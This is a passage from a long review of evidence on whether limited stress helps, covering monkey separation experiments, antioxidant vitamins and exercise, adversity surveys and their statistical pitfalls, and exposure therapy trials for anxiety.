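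Extra mothering can't explain the result. It was a plausible explanation because when researchers briefly remove rat pups from the nest, the mother licks and grooms them more afterwards, and rats that are licked a lot grow up calmer even if nobody ever removes them. In 2006 the Stanford team tested it with 30 monkeys in three groups. They removed the monkeys in one group alone, removed those in another with their mothers, and left the third group undisturbed. The monkeys removed with their mothers received less maternal care at home than either of the other groups. Yet both groups that had gone through the sessions later had smaller cortisol responses to an unfamiliar place than the undisturbed monkeys. Lyons and Parker think some minimum of maternal care is probably still necessary for the effect, and note that all their monkeys received more than is typical in the wild.

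A larger study tested whether the amount of early stress matters. In *Nonlinear relationship between early life stress exposure and subsequent resilience in monkeys*, Parker, Buckmaster and colleagues (2019) compared 62 monkeys that had experienced between zero and three kinds of stressor: separation from the group, separation from the mother, and an injection before each session. Monkeys with one or two stressors were later less anxious than undisturbed monkeys, while those with all three were about as anxious as undisturbed ones on most measures. Parker and colleagues describe this as a J-shaped curve.

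The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the 62 monkeys came from the earlier experiments, including every animal in the two groups that benefited. The injected monkeys came from a later cohort, so another difference between the cohorts might explain why they gained less, although the undisturbed monkeys in the two cohorts were similar. The heaviest dose also failed to help but did no clear harm, so the experiment didn't show the damaging end of a hormetic curve.

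Nobody outside this team appears to have repeated the monkey experiments. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, a review of methods that might help rescued apes, advises caution in generalizing from them because one team did all the work and reused some of the animals. The team extended its findings in *Coping and glucocorticoid receptor regulation by stress inoculation* (Lee, Buckmaster and colleagues, 2014), which reports that stress inoculation kept adult females from losing some of their taste for sugar water after a later separation. Such a loss is a common sign of reduced pleasure in animals. Many experiments on rodents also support the general idea. However, *Seeding Stress Resilience through Inoculation* finds no agreed animal model, because researchers have used so many different stressors and tests.

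The original experiments were small, but they were randomized and the effects showed up on several tests, so the benefit to these monkeys is probably real. A total of ten hours of separation made them bolder for at least two years. They resemble the fast learner in the earlier calculation, for whom some practice did more good than harm. But the comparison group lived in undisturbed cages with constant food and unusually attentive mothers, so the ten hours may have made up for an upbringing with almost no difficulty. That would support the claim that some stress is better than none, but it would give no reason to add stress for a child who already has plenty.

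### Vitamins that may blunt exercise

The monkey experiments added a stressor, while *Antioxidants prevent health-promoting effects of physical exercise in humans* (Ristow et al., 2009) describes an attempt to suppress one chemical effect of a stressor, exercise. Ristow and colleagues put 39 healthy young men, 19 previously untrained and 20 already trained, through four weeks of exercise. Some of the men took daily supplements of vitamins C (1,000 mg) and E (400 international units), antioxidants that can neutralize reactive oxygen molecules.

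The main outcome was insulin sensitivity, which exercise normally improves and which is low in people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers infused insulin into each man at a steady rate and measured how much glucose he needed to keep his blood sugar constant. The more glucose he needed, the better he was responding to the insulin. Insulin sensitivity improved only in the men who took no vitamins, whether or not they had trained before. Muscle samples and blood tests fitted the same explanation, since exercise increased the body's own antioxidant defences only in men without the supplements.

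Later trials cast considerable doubt on this trial's clear evidence that suppressing a sign of stress can prevent the adaptation. In *Effect of antioxidant supplementation on insulin sensitivity in response to endurance exercise*, Yfanti, Nielsen and colleagues measured the same kind of outcome in 21 young men and found that insulin sensitivity improved despite the vitamins. Their trial used half as much vitamin C and had a longer training period of 12 weeks. Those differences might explain the conflicting results, but both trials included so few men that the conflict could also be due to chance.

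The evidence is more consistent for changes inside muscle cells. *Vitamin C and E supplementation hampers cellular adaptation to endurance training* (2014) randomly assigned 54 young adults to take vitamins or a placebo during 11 weeks of endurance training. The vitamins weakened some molecular signs of adaptation, but fitness improved by about the same amount in both groups. *Vitamin C and E supplementation prevents some of the cellular adaptations* (Morrison, Hughes and colleagues, 2015) also found that vitamins blocked some cellular changes.

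The vitamins seem to have little effect on the fitness people gain from exercise. *The effects of vitamin C and E on exercise-induced physiological adaptations* (Clifford, Jeffries and colleagues, 2019) combined 18 randomized trials. Eight of them, with 189 participants, measured aerobic fitness by the greatest rate at which people could use oxygen. Participants taking vitamins improved by 0.14 standard deviations less than those who weren't, with a margin of error from 0.43 less to 0.15 more. One standard deviation is a typical difference between people. Endurance differed by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the supplements had no significant effect on muscle mass or strength.

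Clifford and colleagues conclude that the vitamins don't inhibit the gains from training. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the trials were small enough to miss a moderate loss, and Clifford and colleagues call for larger ones. A few individual results point towards harm. In one trial, older adults on vitamins gained about 2.5% less lean mass from strength training, and in another, young adults gained less upper-body strength. The review also didn't combine results on insulin sensitivity, Ristow and colleagues' main outcome, so it doesn't settle whether they were right about it.

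The vitamins may not have suppressed the signal. *Influence of vitamin C and vitamin E on redox signaling* (2015) found no direct evidence that they interfere with the production of reactive oxygen during exercise, and argued on theoretical grounds that they probably have little effect on the signals. If they do blunt adaptation, they may do it in some other way. The Linus Pauling Institute, a nutrition research centre named after a famous advocate of vitamin C, objected instead that supplements may have reduced the men's need to make their own antioxidants. A weaker adaptation would then be no loss as long as they kept taking the pills.

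Mănescu and colleagues try to reconcile the results by considering when people take the supplements. They find that the evidence for weaker molecular signals is most consistent when people take high doses of vitamins C and E for long periods and close to important training sessions. They advise athletes to avoid this while trying to get fitter, but think some antioxidants may be worth using during a crowded tournament or in extreme heat, when an athlete needs to perform now and can adapt later. Both recommendations are plausible, though much of the case for them rests on molecular signals, which the fitness results have not closely followed.

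The level of reactive oxygen and the gene activity in a muscle sample are both only proxies for whether the vitamins help. Ristow and colleagues' finding became famous because the supplements seemed to worsen something closer to health. The later trials suggest that a treatment can change the biological signs of adaptation without making people noticeably less fit.

### Four ways for a stress response to go wrong

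Stress responses can also do harm, by adding to a person's allostatic load. In *Allostasis and allostatic load*, Bruce McEwen describes four patterns.

In the pattern that McEwen calls repeated hits, each response is normal but there are too many of them. A person whose blood pressure surges at work every day may damage her arteries even though each surge ends properly. In another pattern, the body fails to adapt. Most people who give the same kind of speech several times release less cortisol as they get used to it, but a minority respond to the later speeches almost as strongly as to the first. The body can also fail to shut a response off, as when blood pressure stays high long after a stressful task has ended. In all three patterns, the body is exposed to too much of its own stress response, so calming that response should help.

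The remaining pattern is an inadequate response, and calming the body further could make it worse. Cortisol helps to restrain inflammation. If the adrenal glands release too little of it under stress, the immune system can overreact and damage healthy tissue. Lewis rats, which produce unusually little of the equivalent hormone under stress, are prone to inflammatory and autoimmune disease. Without extra hormone, people with Addison's disease, whose adrenal glands are failing, can die from an infection or operation that others would survive. A clinic that counted every fall in cortisol as progress would mistake Addison's disease for an improvement in health.

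A small cortisol response can therefore mean either that an animal is coping well or that its defences are failing. The hormone readings alone could not have shown which was true of the inoculated monkeys. Their behaviour is better evidence that they were coping well. They explored more, ate more in an unfamiliar place and solved the box puzzle, which a sick or exhausted animal would be unlikely to do.

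### When a stressor helps

The stressors that did some good were limited. The monkeys, for example, spent only an hour alone. By contrast, a standard method for producing signs of depression in mice involves repeatedly exposing a male to attacks from an aggressive, unfamiliar mouse. López-Otín and Kroemer describe how these attacks keep the animal's stress hormones active, cause inflammation and change its behaviour.

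Recovery seems to matter as much as the size of the dose. The Stanford team left a week between sessions to give the monkeys ample time to settle. Cosarderelioglu and colleagues cite laboratory work that found something similar in cells. A short exposure to high levels of cortisol improved the performance of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, while a long exposure impaired them and killed cells.

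The evidence on control comes mainly from other experiments. Steven Maier and his colleagues gave pairs of rats identical electric shocks, but only one rat in each pair could turn a wheel to end them. The rats without control were later much worse at escaping shocks they could have avoided. The rats with control did not develop this problem, and the experience protected them when they later faced shocks they could not stop. Because both rats in a pair received the same shocks, the intensity of the shocks can't explain the difference.

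Predictability may help in a similar way. Lyons and Parker discuss studies of macaque monkeys whose mothers had to work for food. Unpredictable changes in the amount of work harmed the emotional development of their young, but a consistently high amount did not appear to. The young squirrel monkeys could not control when their separations began or ended, yet they benefited, so full control can't be essential, at least when a stressor is brief and an animal soon returns to its mother.

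### Stressors and felt distress

These experiments varied stressors, whereas a welfare measure based on distress concerns feelings, which seedlings and muscle cells don't have. Ristow and colleagues' results don't suggest that the vitamins made a hard session less unpleasant. Making exercise more bearable, for example with music, should not reduce how well it trains a runner's muscles, as long as she runs just as hard.

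The monkeys are closer to the human case because their calls and agitation probably reflected fear. But they were also exploring a strange cage, watching strangers and learning that they always went home after an hour. That learning could have made them more resilient, with the fear as an unfortunate side effect. Or, as Parker and colleagues suspected, the fear itself could have helped by making the experience easier to learn from.

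Parker and colleagues tested whether the monkeys had to feel fear to become more resilient. Before each separation, they injected 10 of the monkeys with alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, at a dose that had reduced signs of stress in other monkeys. They gave another 11 an injection without the drug. If fear was necessary, only the monkeys without the drug should have become more resilient. Neither group gained much. The monkeys without the drug explored more on the last day of testing, but the two groups were otherwise alike. The researchers think the injections may have pushed the total stress past the helpful range, which would have left no benefit for the drug to remove.

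They suggest repeating the comparison with monkeys that stay with their mothers during the sessions, so that the injections add to a milder stressor. If monkeys that were calm throughout became just as bold as those that had been afraid, the fear would be an unpleasant side effect of the training that trainers could remove. If only the frightened monkeys improved, that would be rare direct evidence that an unpleasant feeling benefited an animal.

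## Studies of people with little, some and much adversity

Researchers can't randomly assign people to bereavement or divorce, as they can assign young monkeys to be separated from their mothers. To find out whether coping with limited adversity makes people more resilient (the proposed "steeling effect"), they usually count the misfortunes people have already had and compare those who report a few with those who report none or many. These studies cover thousands of people living ordinary lives. Their weakness is that people who have escaped misfortune may differ in other ways from people who haven't.

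### A few misfortunes compared with none

The best-known study of this kind is *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), by Seery, Holman and Silver. They surveyed 2,398 adults from a panel recruited to represent the US population. Participants reported which of 37 kinds of event had ever happened to them, such as a parent's death, physical assault, serious financial difficulties and floods. The researchers counted up to four instances of each. The median was seven events, and 194 people (8.1%) reported none. Three times over the next two years, participants reported their distress, their satisfaction with life and how much health problems interfered with their work and social lives. They also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

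More adversity generally went with worse results on all four measures. But people with two to four past events tended to do best, even better than people with none. To test this pattern, Seery and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve, which has a single bend. They then calculated the curve's slope at zero events and at a high count that about 87% of participants fell below.

| Outcome | Slope at no adversity | Slope at high adversity | Best point on the curve, compared with none |
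|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | −0.23 | +0.45 | 0.13 lower |
| Interference with daily life | −0.36 | +0.48 | 0.26 lower |
| Post-traumatic stress symptoms | −0.35 | +0.40 | 0.28 lower |
| Life satisfaction | +0.34 | −0.33 | 0.29 higher |

The slopes give the change in each outcome, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in adversity. All eight are statistically significant. The last column, calculated from the published coefficients, shows that the apparent benefit is modest, especially for distress. On the same curves, people with high adversity were about 0.38 standard deviations more distressed than people with none, but about equally satisfied with their lives.

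Even at face value, these figures give little reason to add adversity to anyone's life. Of the 2,398 participants, 1,651 had already experienced five or more events, which is above the range where people did best. The study also counted low distress as a good outcome. If the benefit is real, it resembles the fast learner's gain from mock exams.

The result for distress is also the most fragile. In their main analysis, Seery and colleagues used logarithms or similar transformations to keep a few very high counts and symptom scores from dominating. When they repeated the analysis on the original numbers, treating any count above 15 as 15, the slope at zero stayed significant for the other three outcomes but not for distress (p = .16). If the true slope were flat, chance alone would produce one at least that steep about 16% of the time, and the conventional cutoff is 5%.

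### How a quadratic can invent a benefit

The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn makes the more basic objection that a fitted quadratic can show a U that isn't in the data. Suppose people with zero, one, two, three and four past events have average distress scores of 10, 10, 10, 11 and 14. These averages show no benefit from adversity, but the best-fitting quadratic gives 10.2, 9.6, 10.0, 11.4 and 13.8, so people with one event appear to do better than people with none. This happens because a quadratic can't stay flat and then climb, so the curve that best fits the steep rise on the right has to dip on the left.

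*Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018) shows that this error is certain in some situations. A logarithmic curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and a quadratic fitted to one can indicate a peak and a decline every time. A significant squared term therefore doesn't establish a U. Seery and colleagues used a better check, testing the slope at zero, but they took that slope from the same fitted curve.

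Simonsohn proposed fitting two straight lines instead, one to the low values and one to the high values. The relationship counts as a U only if the first line slopes down and the second slopes up, both by more than chance would explain. In the first version of the test, published on the blog Data Colada, the break between the lines falls where the quadratic turns. He later devised a procedure called Robin Hood, which sets the break to make a real U easier to detect. In the example above, a break at two events gives a flat line followed by a rising one, so the false benefit disappears.

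*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) applies the two-lines test to a published claim that employees are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. Employees rated their use of AI from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. About 38% of the employees scored between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply with AI use, and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more. The apparent fall in creativity among heavy users came mostly from the steep rise among light users, and it disappeared when Simonsohn excluded them. The test showed no significant reversal (p = .81). Other U-shapes have passed the test, including two in a paper by Rogier Kievit that Data Colada describes.

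Nobody appears to have published a two-lines test of Seery and colleagues' data. Their main analysis may have been open to the problem because it used a logarithmic scale, which compresses the larger counts. On that scale, the steps from one event to two, from two to four and from four to eight are equally wide. If every event added the same amount of distress, those steps would add one, two and four units, so the line would steepen, and a quadratic fitted to it could dip at the low end. The check on the original counts avoids this difficulty, and three of the four benefits still appeared. However, if harm accelerates at high counts, it could still distort the curve.

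People with two to four events also had better averages when each count was looked at separately, without fitting a curve, so the U may well describe this sample accurately. A two-lines test might still fail to confirm it, because so few participants are to the left of the bend: 194 reported no events and 94 reported exactly one.

### Who reports no adversity at all?

The 194 people with no adversity were 44 years old on average. Reaching that age without any event on the list is unusual, because the list included the deaths and illnesses of loved ones. Seery and colleagues checked whether these people had few others to lose. They were about as likely as people with two to four events to have never married or to live alone, and they rated themselves about as extraverted.

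They did have lower incomes, and they described themselves as less conscientious and less emotionally stable. Adjusting for income, personality, health history and other differences hardly changed the results. The difference in emotional stability is hard to interpret, though. Coping with a few hardships may have made the other participants steadier, as the steeling effect predicts. Or some people may be anxious by temperament, so they avoid risks and have few misfortunes but feel distressed anyway.

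The counts also depend on memory. Seery and colleagues point out that gloomy people probably remember more misfortunes, which would make those who report none look unusually well, the opposite of what the study found. That is a good answer to biased recall, but it doesn't address people who rush through the survey. Someone who answers "no" 37 times to finish sooner is counted in the no-adversity group whatever has happened to her. If she then answers the distress questions carelessly, she will probably score above average for distress, because most people score near the bottom of that scale. Low conscientiousness would also fit this explanation.

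There is no direct evidence that careless answers caused the result, but a fairly small share of them could have. If a fifth of the group were careless and scored one standard deviation higher than the rest, the group's average distress would rise by 0.2 standard deviations, more than the benefit in the table. Carelessness is a weaker explanation for the life satisfaction result, because the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

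Another bias comes from who is left to study. An internet panel of households doesn't include people who died of illness or violence, and it probably includes few who are homeless, in prison or in long-term care. Participants who have had a few misfortunes are therefore more likely than average to have come through well, while adversity has removed nobody from the group that never had any. This would make some adversity look more helpful than it is and a great deal of adversity look less harmful. Dropout during the study was a smaller problem, since about 83% of participants supplied later data and people with more adversity were slightly more likely to stay.

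### Surveys that find a straight line

Several other studies find only that more adversity goes with worse outcomes. In *Introducing two types of psychological resilience*, the number of stressful life events correlated at 0.33 with symptoms of anxiety and depression and at −0.31 with life satisfaction. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line gave essentially the same results. Mc Gee, Höltge and colleagues (2018), in *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience*, looked for the steeling effect in 238 older Swiss adults. They measured people's ability to come to terms with good and bad experiences, and found that neither childhood trauma nor recent stress had a curved relationship with it. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a weak curve.

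Hsieh, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of age and resilience on the dose–response function*, studied 442 healthy adults in Taiwan and found that peace of mind, a questionnaire measure of inner calm, declined as the number of adversities rose. About a quarter of the participants reported no adversity, more than three times the proportion in the American study, probably because the adversity questionnaire asked mainly about traumatic events. Many of these people must have had ordinary setbacks that it didn't ask about. A "no adversity" group defined by trauma may therefore include people whom Seery and colleagues would have placed in the range of adversity with the best outcomes.

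*Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age*, by Siltanen, Pynnönen and colleagues (2025), follows 1,176 Finns born between 1934 and 1944. At about 61, they reported how many of 11 adversities they had experienced before age 16, such as a parent's alcohol problem or being bullied. The researchers used official records to add wartime separation from parents. At about 76, participants named the most stressful event of the past five years and described how well they had recovered. More childhood adversity went with slightly poorer recovery (a standardized effect of −0.13), and depressive symptoms at 61 accounted for the whole link.

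Siltanen and colleagues suggest that childhood adversity made people more depressed in middle age, which then made later events harder to bear. But they measured depression in the same round of examinations in which people recalled their childhoods, so depression may have led people to remember more adversity. They also fitted only straight lines, which would hide any benefit confined to people who had experienced little adversity.

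The evidence that severe events strengthen people is even weaker than the evidence that everyday hardship does. *Sweet are the uses of adversity*, an editorial in a psychiatric journal, concludes from a study by Copeland and colleagues that people seldom achieve resilience after trauma, and that an apparent lack of distress afterwards can be misleading. It suggests looking for benefits in the modest discomfort of setting and meeting challenging goals. Such goals are more like mock exams than like assault or bereavement, because people choose them and can give them up.

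### Family conflict, hardship and chaos in childhood

Studies that follow children as they grow up depend less on distant memories. In *Strengthening through adversity* (2024), Oshri, Howard and colleagues distinguished three kinds of adversity in data on 11,878 American children, who were about ten years old at the start. Threat meant family conflict, such as frequent fights or relatives hitting each other. Deprivation covered poverty, a poor neighbourhood, low parental education and few shared dinners. Unpredictability combined a disorderly home with parents who were moody, disorganized or bad with money.

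Two years later, children from homes with a little conflict had developed fewer emotional problems, such as anxiety and sadness, than children from homes with almost none. Limited deprivation was likewise associated with fewer behaviour problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking. Oshri and colleagues placed 33% of the children in a range where more conflict appeared to strengthen them, but only 5% in the equivalent range for deprivation.

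These curves are open to doubt because the benefit appears only with a cubic, a formula whose curve can bend twice, and not with a quadratic. In the cubic for family conflict, emotional problems fall as conflict rises from its lowest level, then increase, then fall again in the families with the most conflict. Few people would conclude that more conflict would help children in those families. If the second fall is an artifact of the formula, the first may be too.

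The benefits also didn't last. Oshri and colleagues ran eight tests of cubic terms, covering two kinds of adversity and two kinds of problem at two points in time. Two of the four tests after two years were significant, and none of the four after three years were. The models, which included age, sex and family income, explained only 2 to 3% of the change in children's problems after two years. With almost 12,000 children, even a very small effect can reach statistical significance.

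No level of unpredictability appeared beneficial. The more chaotic the home, the more behaviour problems children developed. The paper's abstract reports the same result for emotional problems, but its detailed results show no significant link. Oshri and colleagues reason that children learn to cope with things that follow a pattern and can learn little from chaos. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't test it well, because they measured unpredictability two years into the study and could relate it only to problems in the third year, when limited conflict and deprivation showed no benefit either.

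The steeling effect might work through skills instead of symptoms. Davies, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity, children's emotion processing*, tested this in 238 families with children aged about four. Trained observers watched videos of parents and children building a tower of blocks and discussing discipline, and rated how intrusive, detached or insensitive the parents were. About a year later, the researchers tested how well the children recognized emotions and controlled their impulses, for example by leaving a gift unopened for three minutes.

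Self-control and emotion recognition both peaked among children whose parents were somewhat less harsh than average, and were lower at either extreme. On the self-control curve, 42% of the children were in the range where harsher parenting went with better self-control. But when Davies and colleagues checked where the slope differed significantly from zero, harsher parenting went with better self-control for only 6% of children and with better emotion recognition for none. It went with poorer self-control for 57% and poorer emotion recognition for 53%. In the abstract, they describe the results as steeling effects, which fits the shape of the curve but is misleading about the balance between benefit and harm.

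The use of trained observers matters because earlier results seem to depend on who reports the data. Davies and colleagues cite research that found a curved relationship between harsh parenting and children's problems when the same person reported both, but not when different people did. In another study they cite, teenagers whose parents were moderately stressed were the least distressed at the time, but the researchers didn't find this pattern in later distress.

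*Growth following adversity is rare* compares changes in adversity with changes in children's and adolescents' personalities. Young people whose adversity increased more made smaller gains in self-control, with a correlation of −0.50 by their own reports and −0.31 by their parents'. They also reported smaller gains in emotional stability, but their parents' reports showed no significant link. Poor self-control can get a teenager into trouble, so the effect of adversity may not explain the whole correlation. Even so, if hardship commonly built character, we would expect these young people to have made larger gains.

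### Does past hardship soften later blows?

A steeling effect should be most visible when something new goes wrong. Seery and colleagues tested this by asking participants about adverse events in the previous six months and then following their distress, adjusting for their earlier distress. For people with no earlier adversity, each standard deviation increase in recent events went with 0.27 standard deviations more distress, compared with 0.12 for people with a high count of earlier adversities. The fitted curve is lowest between these groups, at about 0.03, so recent events were barely related to distress in people with a moderate history.

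Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In *An Upside to Adversity* (2013), people with a moderate number of past adverse events reacted less negatively to pain than people with none or many, and showed a more favourable bodily response while taking a test. Everyone in a laboratory faces the same stressor, which avoids the problem that one person's "serious illness in the family" may be much worse than another's. But the participants' past adversity wasn't randomly assigned, so the study doesn't rule out differences between them that existed before it.

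In a longer Dutch study, *Steeling or Sensitizing?*, Kok, Twisk and colleagues (2021) followed 2,069 adults, aged 55 to 84 when they joined, for up to 16 years. They asked whether past misfortunes made new ones easier to bear ("steeling") or harder ("sensitizing"). The more events people had been through, the less their depressive symptoms rose after another. The pattern came mainly from changes within the same person over time, so lifelong differences in temperament or upbringing can't easily explain it.

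This is some of the better evidence for a steeling effect, but it has a statistical weakness. Kok and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the depression score, so they compared proportional changes rather than changes in points. A rise of four points doubles a score of 4 but adds only a third to a score of 12. People with more past events already had more depressive symptoms, so the same rise in points would look smaller for them even if they had learned nothing about coping. Using the logarithm may therefore have created or exaggerated the effect.

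Even if the steeling effect is real, it doesn't mean that these people gained overall, because each additional event still went with more depressive symptoms. A widow who suffers less from her brother's death because she has already lost her husband is not better off for having lost both. The effect was weaker in people who felt more in control of their lives, contrary to what the researchers expected. Kok and colleagues tentatively suggest that older people benefit from accepting that some events are outside their control, which differs from the idea that practice with adversity builds confidence.

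What people learn from adversity probably depends on the event. Seery and colleagues cite evidence that people who have been through a flood or an earthquake cope better with another one, and that a second divorce reduces life satisfaction less than the first. Repeated unemployment does the opposite, and each spell lowers satisfaction further. Someone who has survived a flood may know what to save and whom to call. Someone who loses a third job may learn little except that employers don't want her, and she may also use up her savings. A simple count of events includes both experiences that prepare people for the future and experiences that exhaust them.

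### Eight days without a stressor

Most of the events in these studies are serious, but Charles, Mogle and colleagues (2021) looked at everyday stressors in *The Mixed Benefits of a Stressor-Free Life*. Interviewers telephoned 2,711 American adults on eight consecutive evenings and asked about arguments, arguments they had avoided, trouble at work or at home, discrimination, and problems affecting friends or relatives. About 10% (264 people) reported no stressor on any day.

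This group had less negative affect and more positive affect, averaged 0.6 fewer chronic illnesses and had fewer daily symptoms such as headaches. Some months earlier, they had also rated their satisfaction with life higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.8. These comparisons take account of age, education, sex, marriage and work. But they scored lower on tests of memory, reasoning and mental speed, and the gap was about as large as the average gap between people in the study who were eight years apart in age.

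On an average day, they also worked 27 minutes less than the others, spent 10 minutes less giving emotional support and 7 minutes less receiving it, and watched 20 minutes more television. They reported fewer good events too, such as a pleasant conversation or a success at work. Charles and colleagues therefore interpret stressors as a sign that a person is engaged with other people and with demanding activities. Other people are the most common source of both daily stressors and daily pleasures, so someone who sees more people will have more of both. On this reading, conversation and problem-solving keep the mind active, and arguments are a by-product.

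The study gives no good reason to think that stress improves cognition. Participants took the tests before the eight days began, so the stressors they reported that week can't have affected their scores. Charles and colleagues reasonably treat the week as a sample of how people usually live, but then stressors could affect cognition, or cognition could affect how many stressors people report. People whose memory is failing may give up work and see fewer friends, and so have fewer arguments. Or they may forget by the evening that they had an argument in the morning. The no-stressor group also had less education, and adjusting for three broad categories of education may not have removed its influence on test scores.

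Reporting habits could explain other parts of the pattern. Someone who dislikes complaining might not mention an argument, a headache or a chronic illness. Charles and colleagues note that the no-stressor group reported plenty of television and positive feeling, so its members weren't saying little about everything, but they may have left out only the bad things. They also completed fewer interviews on average (7.0 compared with 7.4), which gave them less opportunity to mention a stressor.

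A closer test of whether stress affects thinking would compare the same person in stressful and calm moments. Zavala, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Mindset and Perceived Stress*, did this with 286 adults aged 40 to 70, who rated their stress and took short tests of memory and speed three times a day for eight days. They found no significant link between stress and performance in either direction. Their results concern only effects within the day, so years of demanding company and work could still protect the mind.

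If Charles and colleagues are right about engagement, an adviser who helped someone settle a quarrel with her sister would remove a stressor without harming her. Advising her to stop seeing her sister would remove the same stressor but might also leave her less active. Judged by a count of stressors, the two would be equally successful. But the quieter group was slightly more satisfied with life, so a person who has a calm week and watches a lot of television isn't necessarily making a mistake.

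### Wear on the body and length of life

Allostatic load is meant to capture slow damage to the body that questionnaires can miss. Researchers usually measure it by counting how many of a person's markers, such as blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol and stress hormones, are at risky levels. *Do Stress Trajectories Predict Mortality in Older Men?* (Aldwin, Molitor and colleagues, 2011) cites several studies in which people with higher scores were more likely to die during follow-up.

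That is good evidence that the score identifies people in poor health, but much weaker evidence that it measures stress. High blood pressure and high blood sugar raise the risk of heart disease whether they come from years of worry, an inherited tendency, a bad diet or an existing illness. A score built from such markers would predict illness and death even if stress had nothing to do with them. Researchers also choose different markers and cut-offs, so the same person might have a high load in one study but not in another.

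If allostatic load mostly reflected stress, people with more stressful lives should have higher load scores. Aldwin and colleagues report that few studies had tested this, and that those that had generally found little or no relationship. Koo and colleagues also found a weak link between load and depressive symptoms in young adults. This may be partly because questionnaires cover the past month or year, while the damage takes decades. A distress score can't substitute for a measurement of allostatic load, or vice versa.

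Aldwin and colleagues tried to cover a longer period by tracking stressful events directly. They used up to nine reports between 1985 and 2002 from each of 1,443 men in the Boston area, who were 60 on average at the start. They left out events involving the men's own health, since illness predicts death. The men fell into groups with low, moderate and high stress, and stress declined gradually with age in every group. If moderate stress toughens people, the moderate group should have lived longest.

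Among the 977 men with complete information, the risk of dying at any given time was 42% higher in the moderate group than in the low group, and 37% higher in the high group, after adjusting for education, smoking, drinking and other differences. This contradicts the idea that a moderate amount of stress is best. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of allostatic load, under which the high group should have done worst, but the two figures are too close to rank the moderate and high groups with confidence.

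The low-stress men weren't free of stress, so the study can't show what happens to people with none. All the men had been healthy enough to enrol in the 1960s and had lived long enough to give at least three reports, so the study probably missed those whom stress had harmed earliest. The adjustments may not have removed every difference between the groups, since failing health can cause money trouble or retirement before it appears in a health questionnaire.

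Selection of this kind can also make a stressor look protective. Aldwin and colleagues mention one study in which people who cared for a sick relative died sooner than others, and another in which they lived longer. A likely reason for the second result is that healthy people are more willing and able to provide care.

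## Clinical trials of relieving distress at once

Clinical trials are the most direct test of whether relieving distress can harm people, because researchers decide at random who receives a treatment. If a treatment lowers distress in the first week but the treated group is worse off than the control group a year later, the treatment probably caused the harm, provided the groups started out alike and most people stayed in the trial. Studies of adversity, in contrast, compare people whose lives had already gone differently.

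### How relief keeps a fear alive

Therapists who treat anxiety disorders have long regarded quick relief as part of the problem. *Exposure to exposure* gives the usual explanation, which comes from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a family of treatments that work on people's thoughts and habits. When a person encounters something she believes is dangerous, she acts to prevent the harm or reduce the danger. Therapists call this a safety behaviour.

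Take a new mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive fears and perform rituals to relieve them. She believes that germs on her hands will kill her baby:

*she touches a door handle → fear rises → she washes for ten minutes → fear falls → the baby stays well → she credits the washing*

She never finds out what would have happened if she hadn't washed, so she keeps her belief. The episode may even feel like a narrow escape, which strengthens the belief. Because washing brings relief within minutes, she is also more likely to wash next time. Avoiding door handles altogether would have the same effect, and so would seeking reassurance. Her husband can tell her that her hands are clean, and she will feel better until the doubt returns and she asks him, or a chatbot, again.

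Exposure therapy breaks this sequence. The mother and her therapist start with something mildly frightening and work up until she touches the handle, doesn't wash, and picks up the baby while she is still afraid. The baby stays well, and this time she can't credit the washing. She learns that the danger is smaller than she predicted and that she can bear the fear. And because she doesn't wash, relief no longer rewards washing.

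Exposure therapy makes people feel worse before they feel better. *Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice* describes a computer simulation of a patient with panic attacks. When the simulated patient began exposure, panic rose suddenly, then faded over time even though the patient had stopped avoiding things. The simulation shows why a clinic that judged treatments by the first week's distress might abandon exposure, but it can't show that real patients improve.

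This applies only when the fear is exaggerated. A woman who avoids a violent partner is right to fear him, so avoiding him does not keep her from unlearning a mistaken fear.

### Trials of exposure

*Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment*, which draws on Cochrane's reviews of trials, puts the average effect of CBT on anxiety disorders at 0.68 standard deviations, so the average treated patient ends up with milder symptoms than about 75% of untreated patients. *Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Panic Disorder and Agoraphobia* covers 31 studies of CBT delivered through computers, phones or virtual reality, and finds a similar effect of 0.70 compared with passive controls.

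Such figures can overstate a therapy's benefit, because many trials compare it with a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no attention and know that they are missing out. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Bandelow, 2026) therefore relies on trials with an active comparison, such as the same number of ordinary conversations with someone who isn't a therapist. People with PTSD relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge. CBT for PTSD, in which patients usually confront the memory, outperformed the active comparisons by 0.64 standard deviations. Correcting for negative results that researchers probably never published reduced the advantage to 0.35.

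These trials tested whole treatment packages, so they don't show that exposure is the part that works. A comparison with relaxation is more informative, since relaxation aims to calm people directly. *When Attempts to Help Backfire* (Dunning, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that made this comparison in young people with anxiety disorders. In the group given exposure-based CBT, 57.3% improved enough to count as responders, compared with 19.2% in the relaxation group, and symptoms fell more than twice as fast. Dropout rates were similar, which is reassuring because exposure deliberately provokes fear.

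In a meta-analysis of 75 trials with 5,412 participants, treatments that included more exposure had slightly larger effects, and those that spent more time on relaxation had smaller ones. In another study, children's rate of improvement nearly doubled once exposure began. *Determinants of Exposure Therapy Implementation in Clinical Practice* notes that NICE, the British health guidance body, treats exposure as an essential part of CBT for OCD.

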